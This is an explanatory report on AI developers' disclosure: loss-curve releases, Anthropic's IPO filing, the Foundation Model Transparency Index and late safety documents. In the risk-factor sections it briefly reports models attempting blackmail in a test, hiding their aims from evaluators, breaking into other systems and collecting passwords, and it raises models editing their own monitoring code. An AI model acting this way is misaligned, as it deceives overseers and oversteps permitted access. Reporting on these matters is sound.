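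OpenAI was the first to publish, on November 22, when its chief scientist released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper gave figures for models from GPT-3.5 to the current GPT-6.2 Astra, and for an unreleased internal model. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and to stay within each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

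Outsiders used the data immediately. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called it "great and rare transparency" and took it as evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving. Two days after the release, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast. The public could not have seen this important change in the pace of AI before OpenAI released the numbers.

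Anthropic followed on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, notes that the data went back to the first Claude model in 2023 and included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model on the company's internal capability measure.

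On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he, too, admitted that disclosure carried a competitive disadvantage and judged the subject too important to keep secret.

Peer pressure probably helped. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing the data to its own real detriment and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's reaction: "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic's release followed four days later. This looks like a small case of unraveling, although both companies were already discussing how to slow frontier AI development, and Anthropic may have planned to publish anyway.

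Both companies also revealed less than DeepSeek had. A loss curve shows how well training went but not how to do it, and a curve that ends with a strong unreleased model is good publicity. DeepSeek's figures allow a fairly precise estimate of the computation used for V3. McCandlish gave only an upper limit, about thirty times as high, and applied it to "most" of a group of models he did not name. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), that Anthropic's most powerful models could well have exceeded that limit.

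Outsiders also can't easily check or compare the curves. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the test. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) explained in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 960, but one company's system splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its model would seem closer to a common limit than an equally capable OpenAI model.

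Kaplan also doubted that limiting loss would be enough by itself. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The higher scores came from later training. A company subject only to a limit on loss could keep improving its models at that later stage, which may bring safety problems of its own.

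McCandlish's figure had the most direct consequence for regulation. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ calculations as a starting point for California's reporting law, and since June 2026 it had recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believed its training was more efficient than theirs. Legislators had been debating the threshold without knowing whether most of Anthropic's new models fell above or below it.

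## Anthropic's stock-market filing: how the need for capital shapes disclosure

Anthropic published its loss curve fifteen days after its shares began trading. It could have kept the curve secret, but it had to file a public registration statement to sell the shares. That document runs to about 240,000 words and covers Anthropic's accounts, its contracts, who controls it and how it might fail.

US law generally requires a company to file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. The company chooses whether to sell shares, but the law determines most of what the statement must contain. If the statement contains a material error or omits something investors needed to know, buyers can sue the company, the directors who signed it and the banks that sold the shares. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A misleading system card is much less likely to lead to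 a lawsuit, so the filing is a good test of whether legal risk makes a developer more forthcoming.

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the statement on October 26 and amended it on November 2. Its shares began trading on November 19. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest initial public offering ever.

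### What the accounts revealed

Before the filing, Anthropic had published only its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, lists what was missing: quarterly revenue, profit margins, net income and how far sales depended on a few customers. Other companies' disclosures filled some gaps. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a competitor had disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract in its own filing.

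Outsiders' estimates could be far off. In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic as an investment, although three of its five criteria depended on disclosures that did not yet exist. It had to guess, for example, net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier. PitchBook's conservative estimate was 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. Anthropic put the figure at about 900% as of September 30. Three months of growth, and perhaps a different definition, explain part of the gap. Even so, an investor who had followed Milgrom's theory and read Anthropic's silence as bad news would have been very wrong.

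*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the main figures from the November amendment.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
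| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. The adjusted margin leaves out that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares.

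The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, and most of it came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $100 note converts into shares that are now worth $150, the company owes the lender something worth $150 and must record a $50 loss, even though it has paid no money. Anthropic's net losses therefore grew as investors valued it more highly. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operating losses were about $1.3 billion, but its net losses came to about $104 billion, a figure that on its own would have suggested the business was collapsing.

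Critics worried most about the $895.4 billion total of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Customers can reduce their use of Claude fairly quickly, but some of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments whatever the demand.

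Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, complained that these commitments were in the footnotes while the headline figures looked healthy, and that nobody had formally audited the 2026 results. Unaudited interim accounts are normal in a US filing. Still, Scherer could make the argument only because Anthropic had published the total, which it had left blank in the October version.

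### OpenAI's two revenue figures

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the true figure was $20 billion lower. Its sources said someone had adjusted the higher number to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes on the rest. The developer might report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just $80 of revenue. Either could be defensible, because under accounting standards the right method depends mostly on who controls the service before the customer gets it. A reader who has only the revenue total can't tell which method the developer used.

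The difference determined whether OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year, or well behind it. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing".

Anthropic's results also leaked, with slightly different figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quoted Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue and an 11% adjusted margin. Days later, Anthropic reported $17.0 billion and 15%. Managers still choose what to adjust for, but the filing made them define the adjustment. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also had law firms working on a share offering, so OpenAI may soon have to define its own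 figures.

### Two newcomers in Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Beijing developer with roots at Tsinghua University, and MiniMax, a younger Shanghai company, listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Their prospectuses contained the kind of information that DeepSeek left out when it published the cost of a single training run.

Zhipu reported 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan. It spent about seven times its revenue on research and development, mostly for computing power. Around 85% of its sales in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own systems, so its business resembled a software contractor's more than OpenAI's.

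MiniMax had revenue of $30.5 million in 2024 and lost $465 million. Its adjusted loss was just over half that amount, mainly because it excluded the increase in recorded debt from securities that, like Anthropic's, counted as a bigger debt when the company became more valuable. Most of MiniMax's customers were consumers using products such as the companion app Talkie, and more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China.

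None of this made either company look cheap to run. A company selling shares can't report only its most impressive cost figure, because it must also report what it spent on salaries, failed experiments and everything else.

### Why companies talk more before they sell shares

A company's managers know more about it than the people buying its shares do. If investors think a share is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120, they will pay $100, and a company whose shares are worth $120 loses $20 on each one it sells. It can avoid some of that loss by giving investors evidence of its quality. But a company whose shares are worth $80 can also disclose more, choosing its most favorable facts and selling shares before investors learn the rest.

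In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), the accounting researchers Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm tried to tell these two motives apart by comparing listed companies that were issuing more shares with similar companies that were not. Starting about six months before the offering, the issuers disclosed much more, especially in the categories where managers had the most discretion. The increase was largest when existing shareholders were selling some of their shares in the offering, and it remained after Lang and Lundholm controlled for the companies' current and future earnings. However, the issuers did not make more forecasts, the type of disclosure that securities law most discourages before an offering.

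Shares in companies that had kept their disclosure steady rose before the offering, fell only a little when it was announced, and behaved normally afterwards. Shares in companies that had sharply increased their disclosure also rose beforehand, but they fell much further at the announcement and kept doing worse than the comparison group. Lang and Lundholm concluded that the extra disclosure may have hyped the stock, and that the hype may have worked, because the price had only partly corrected by the time of the sale.

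The study can't show what managers intended. A company might talk more because it has had an unusually good half-year, and then disappoint people when business returns to normal.

The law required most of what Anthropic published in its filing, so the filing doesn't fit neatly into this comparison. Its warnings about AI are even harder to classify, because an AI developer can make its product sound valuable to investors by describing how dangerous it is. Months before the filing, *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026) accused Anthropic of doing this, citing its announcements about Mythos Preview's hacking ability and an earlier model's attempt at blackmail in a test.

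### What Anthropic told investors about danger

The risk factors section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it also wrote that its best models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It called its safeguards incomplete and said they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter because US courts have let investors sue companies that described something as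 a mere possibility when it had already happened.

Some of the filing's most useful passages concern how well Anthropic can tell what its own models are doing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If Claude misbehaved, it could damage that work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic added that its models were getting better at hiding their aims, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The company also disclosed that four models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

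Anthropic was fairly direct about the conflict between safety and growth. It wrote that its success depends on having the best models and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The November amendment added a warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework from which it had dropped a unilateral commitment to pause. Internal estimates suggested that the company might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety requirements.

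Regulators and the public would want to know that Anthropic might soon cross this threshold, because a frontier laboratory's mistakes could affect everyone. An investor could read the same disclosure as excellent news. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as having AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to disclose the threshold and a commercial reason to want investors to hear about it.

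### Did legal liability make the company more candid?

Before the filing, The State of AI, a news site, argued that Anthropic's need for capital would shape what it disclosed. The site said that Anthropic had for years been able to talk about extinction with almost no consequences, and that doing so had helped set it apart from its competitors. In a securities filing, its directors would have to sign a description of the risks and be accountable for it.

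The filing supports this argument most clearly on matters of fact. Anthropic did not publish its operating result or total commitments until it had to. On safety, the filing put admissions about declining oversight and uninsurable losses in one document, for readers who might never have opened a system card.

But the lawyers who draft risk factors are mainly trying to prevent lawsuits. A company can get into serious trouble for omitting a risk that later materialises, but almost never for including one that doesn't. It therefore makes sense to list everything, and an investor who reads ninety pages of risks learns little about which are likely. Milgrom's salesman hid bad facts by reporting only a few good ones, whereas a prospectus can hide them among hundreds of others described in the same tone.

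Liability can also weaken a warning. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The filing describes this risk in a sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised" and adds conditions about appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz complained that the company mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, while trying to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives it a reason to make fewer of them.

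The disclosure that a model collected passwords and read someone's personal information is hard to reconcile with the charge of hype, because it makes the model harder to sell to a bank. But alarming claims, like flattering ones, can raise a share price if they imply that the technology is powerful. The threat of lawsuits seems to have considerably improved Anthropic's disclosure about its finances and past events. It did much less for judgements about future danger, which are as hard to disprove in a prospectus as in a system card.

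### Why a good prospectus can leave the public uninformed

A shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected cost of $100 billion. If the disaster also destroyed the company, shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion, an expected loss of $15 billion. Other people bear the remaining $85 billion, and the share price doesn't have to reflect it. Insurance wouldn't cover the difference either, since Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophe.

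Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a similar complaint about more ordinary harms. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with Oxfam. The prospectus mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of abilities people no longer practise. He wants the company to file a separate "Public Risk Statement" on how its products harm people other than its investors.

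Several of Chakravorti's examples involve other organisations' systems, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, and Anthropic could hardly report on those. His argument about Anthropic's legal form is stronger. The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He says its reports so far describe effort more than results.

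Some investors have reason to care about harm to outsiders. A pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster that Anthropic caused would hurt the fund's other holdings. That may help explain why New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees the city's pension investments, urged Anthropic to pause the offering. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Levine wanted the company to resolve concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development first.

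### The statement before the sale

On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control yet "races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly described the signers as a rare coalition. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

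Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported three more specific charges: that Anthropic sold self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's filing largely confirms the first. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less convincing, because the company published the new policy and outside researchers analysed it. Anthropic's support for a lower computing threshold in California's reporting law complicates the lobbying charge but doesn't disprove it.

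Anthropic had already given investors its side of the argument in the filing. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did the same. The signers see this as the reasoning of a company that, in the words of Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The two sides disagree about whether a careful company should race at all, and more disclosure would not settle that.

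Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that officials from five Democratic-led states also wanted Anthropic to explain how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to go public. The company was due to set its share price that day, which left little time for an answer. Critics can threaten to put off buyers before a sale, but afterwards they must rely more on regulators and shareholders. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic had warned its shareholders they might find it difficult to replace the directors.

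## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: a standard for what should be disclosed

US securities law sets out what companies must tell their investors, but in October 2023 no US law set out what AI developers must tell the public. That month, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton drew up their own list, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer and its flagship foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. A company's score is the number of questions it answers well enough.

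The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement from the institute that houses the project, cited the latest results as evidence that the industry was withholding key information. Several large companies did become more secretive, but the average fell mostly because the researchers scored different companies.

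No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their developers have long since replaced.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its questions into three groups. The first 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the people who label it, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, its abilities, the risks the developer tested for and how the company released it. The last 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the developer forbids and how it handles misuse. Each question is worth one point, with no partial credit.

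The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven agreed to write reports on their flagship models. The companies had four weeks, or up to six if they asked. The researchers and an AI agent searched public documents to compile reports on six other companies that the researchers considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on eight. Some of what it found was irrelevant, so the researchers still had to check everything.

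Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and sent every company its provisional score, including those that had not taken part. Companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, by 19.

### What earns a point

To pass question 24, a developer must name the type of chip it used for the final training run and give the number of chips to one significant figure. According to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, IBM passed by reporting 768 Nvidia H100s. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google failed. The company named its own TPUv5p chip and said it had used multiple "pods" of 8,960 chips across several data centres, but did not say how many pods.

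A regulator could learn something from Google's answer, since "multiple" pods means at least 17,920 chips, but strict marking stops companies from earning credit with vague language. Google also lost the point for question 1, on how it acquires data, partly because it introduced its list with "for example", so readers couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

A company can earn a point without revealing much, by saying that a question doesn't apply to it, that a contract forbids it to answer or, on some questions, that a supplier has the information. IBM got three points on human-made training data by reporting that it had acquired no new data of that kind. It also got the point for the question on payments to data suppliers, although the terms of its contract with one of them, Webhose, were confidential. This scoring is fairly generous, but it helps an overseer to know why information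 is missing.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Flagship's weights in 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Closed | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Closed | Company |
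| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Open | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Open | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Closed | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Closed | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Closed | Researchers |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues sort the companies into a top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaging 78, a middle group of seven averaging 36, and a bottom group of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaging 15. (Their paper gives two different scores for both Anthropic and Meta. The ones in the table match the published average.)

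Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Meta's score nearly halved in a year, and the company published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, after its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, and the company got no points for disclosing what went into the model.

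Companies were most secretive about training data. They averaged 15% on its basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data. They averaged 25% on how much people use the model and for what, and 26% on computing power. They averaged 69% on their rules for acceptable use, which customers need and which protect the company in a dispute.

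Companies' disclosure of test results is roughly what the economics of disclosure would predict. At release, 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only four published results for most of the risks they had named. None reported how much their training data overlapped with the benchmark questions, so customers can't tell how much of a good score came from the model having seen the answers.

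Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost. IBM put the total for one version of its Granite model at $10 million. The final pretraining run cost $2 million, data processing cost $4 million, and experiments and later training cost another $4 million. If other developers' budgets are at all similar, a figure like DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 could be a small part of the true cost.

But Granite is a small model. IBM reported about 5.7 × 10²³ calculations for its final training run, roughly a sixth of what DeepSeek's figures imply for V3. Wan and colleagues point out that developers say the least about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most. IBM's openness shows that a commercial company can answer nearly all the questions, but outsiders know about as little of the most powerful models as before.

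### Why some companies disclose more

Selling to businesses seems to encourage openness. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those serving both businesses and consumers, and 23 for the two consumer companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks about the data and the safeguards. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds, warning customers about rival models trained on pirated data.

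Four companies is a small sample, though, and Amazon scored only 39. The categories are also crude, since a developer with a mobile app counts as serving consumers even if most of its revenue comes from businesses. One company even declined to take part on the grounds that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for firms selling to businesses.

The link with open weights is weaker. Open developers averaged 50 and closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the three best-known open developers at the time, averaged 30, which is below the closed developers' average.

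DeepSeek's low score is fair, although its detailed technical reports explain its training method unusually well. It came third on disclosure about computing power and did well on the model's design. It was weakest on what happens after release, scoring nothing on usage, effects on the economy, monitoring or safeguards for people building on the model. DeepSeek can't count everyone who runs a downloaded copy of its model, but it could report on the use of its own chatbot.

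Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their scores averaged 38, and all five ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

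The second half of this seems right, since Meta and OpenAI were both well above the average in 2023 and evidently did not think a high rank was worth the effort of keeping. The first half is more doubtful, because xAI came joint last and Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member, avoided being ranked by declining to take part.

There is also a simpler explanation for the middling scores. Large companies employ many people who write usage policies and safety documents, which earn points for what happens after release. They also face copyright lawsuits and have valuable methods to protect, so they disclose less about inputs and lose points there. Forum members scored considerably lower than other companies on inputs and slightly higher on what happens after release, so they could have ended up in the middle even if none of them cared about the ranking.

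Google said that disclosing the amount of computation, along with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", which is the proprietary cost described in economic theory. For questions about training data, it mostly gave security reasons, arguing that attackers could use the details to poison the data. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 questions, that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Outsiders can't test these claims, although IBM's answers suggest that at least some of the information is safe to publish for a less advanced model.

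### How much the scores can show

Most of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 22, and the developer that had led in 2024 with 85 was no longer included.

The researchers also changed most of the questions, keeping only nine of the 100, revising 36 and adding 55 new ones. Several of the revised questions are harder, which may explain some of the six-point fall. But the average for the six companies in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, though most of them were writing their own reports by then, which helps their scores.

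Individual answers are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only total chip-hours.

Companies that took part by writing their own reports scored 54 on average, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Part of this gap probably exists because open companies are more willing to take part. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six questions that a company can pass only if it has already published something, such as model weights or terms of use. Companies that took part averaged 4.6 points on these and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap. So a company's low score may be partly due to not taking part.

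But the extra information in those reports is still disclosure, and companies published some of it only because the researchers asked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered the first edition for which companies wrote their own reports, and they published new information on an average of about 17 questions each. For the 2025 edition, some companies also described how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their weights had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024.

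That influence depends on companies agreeing to answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports, but only 30% did a year later. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers gave them no score. A company without a score is missing from the table, which may well look better than coming last, even though in Milgrom's theory people should assume the worst about a firm that stays silent.

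A point also shows only that a company gave an answer, not that the answer is right. IBM earned points for reporting 768 chips, 120 days of training and 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running for 120 days would total 2.2 million chip-hours, and 832,102 is only about 45 days' worth. Long pauses or stages that used fewer chips, for example, could explain the gap, but IBM didn't have to explain it to earn the points. Its figures were also for Granite 3.0, although the index scored Granite 3.3. Most of IBM's other numbers are consistent with each other, including those for energy, carbon and water.

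A point also doesn't show that an answer is useful. To earn the point for risk tests, a company must give precise results for most of the risks on its own list. Google listed ten risks and reported results for the four most serious, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It failed because it didn't give separate figures for the other six, which were kinds of harmful content. It might have passed with a shorter list. IBM passed with seven scores for problems such as violence, explicit content and leaks of personal information, but had no separate score for weapons or cyberattacks. IBM's tests may be sensible for a small model, but a government worried about catastrophes would learn more from Google's answer.

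Every question in the index counts equally, so disclosing water use adds as much to a company's score as disclosing tests for dangerous abilities. For a reader who cares mostly about one subject, the answers on that subject are more useful than the total.

The researchers publish each company's answers with the reason for every point. They also disclose their own conflicts of interest. The Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. The researchers say the partnerships did not affect the scoring.

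### Shorter forms and other standards

Taking part in the index is a lot of work, particularly for a small company, and one firm refused because its team was too busy. But two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored higher than every big technology company except IBM. The questions about energy and carbon are also easier to answer than they look, because a company that rents its computers can say that the provider hasn't given it the figures.

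The Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, which the OECD runs under a G7 agreement, is less demanding and invites organisations to describe in their own words how they manage risk. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, answers a question about how the company defines and classifies types of AI risk. A small firm could answer it without measuring anything. An overseer would learn how a company describes its procedures, but an open question has no pass mark, and two companies' answers may be hard to compare.

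Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, mostly recommends good practice. In its guidelines on hiring people to prepare training data, it advises companies to pay above the local living wage, try out a project before launching it, choose suitable workers, give them clear instructions and keep in regular contact with them. Google cited these guidelines in its answer to the index's question about data workers. Stanford CRFM gave Google no point because it had described its general approach without saying what the people who worked on Gemini earned, where they lived or how it protected them.

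An overseer needs both kinds of standard: the guidelines to judge what a good employer would do, and the disclosure standard to get the facts that show whether Google did it. Following the guidelines involves paperwork and spending on higher wages and pilot projects, but a small firm that hires no data workers has nothing to pay. Under the organisation's 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models, developers of less capable models also have less to do.

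Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups, has proposed a much shorter form called "AI Model Facts". The name recalls the nutrition label on American food packaging. The form would cover basics such as who built a model, when it was released, what it is for and which languages it handles. A start-up could probably complete it within a day.

Such a label would help customers, and companies would find it hard to oppose. But a developer's website usually has most of this information already, and an overseer would learn almost nothing from the label about dangerous abilities, safety tests or incidents. The firm also has an interest in keeping the form short, because the companies it invests in would have to complete it. Its concern for small companies is still reasonable, since a fixed compliance cost of $200,000 would be trivial for Google but painful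 for a company of ten people. One answer is to ask all developers for the short form and only those with the most capable models for the long one.

Whichever form developers use, somebody has to read and compare the results. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns companies' documents into trading cards so that readers can compare models and spot gaps in the safety evidence. The set is more current than the index because it includes models from 2026, and it requires no extra work from developers. However, it can cover only what they have already published.

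These standards mainly cover models that the public can use. The index scores one released flagship per company, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning a stronger model that only its staff use. This gap matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models in late 2026, and Claude was doing more and more of Anthropic's research.

In 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed what developers should disclose about models they use only internally. An overseer would need to know what the model can do, which systems it can change without a person's approval, and whether anyone is checking its work. A benchmark score would not be enough, because the same model is more dangerous if it can edit the code that monitors it than if it only drafts emails.

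Disclosure of this kind would place very little burden on most small firms, because they rarely have a powerful model they are not trying to sell. Nearly all the burden would fall on the leading developers. Paperwork would be a smaller problem for them than competition, since news of a much stronger in-house model could make rivals speed up, as in Ding's model. To limit that risk, developers could give the sensitive details to a government in confidence and publish a summary.

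## Late model cards and rewritten safety frameworks: whether published promises bind

The transparency index scores companies against a list that researchers wrote. Developers have also promised to publish safety documents with new models and to follow the safety frameworks they have issued. A company should find it harder to dismiss a complaint that it broke its own promises than a low score on the index.

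Some companies have published late or argued that a promise did not cover the model in question, and several have rewritten their frameworks to promise less. Companies have seldom refused outright to keep these promises.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. Google had told the White House that its reports would include safety tests and the results of adversarial testing. It had made similar promises under a G7 code in October 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. On April 2 a spokesperson said the documents were "forthcoming".

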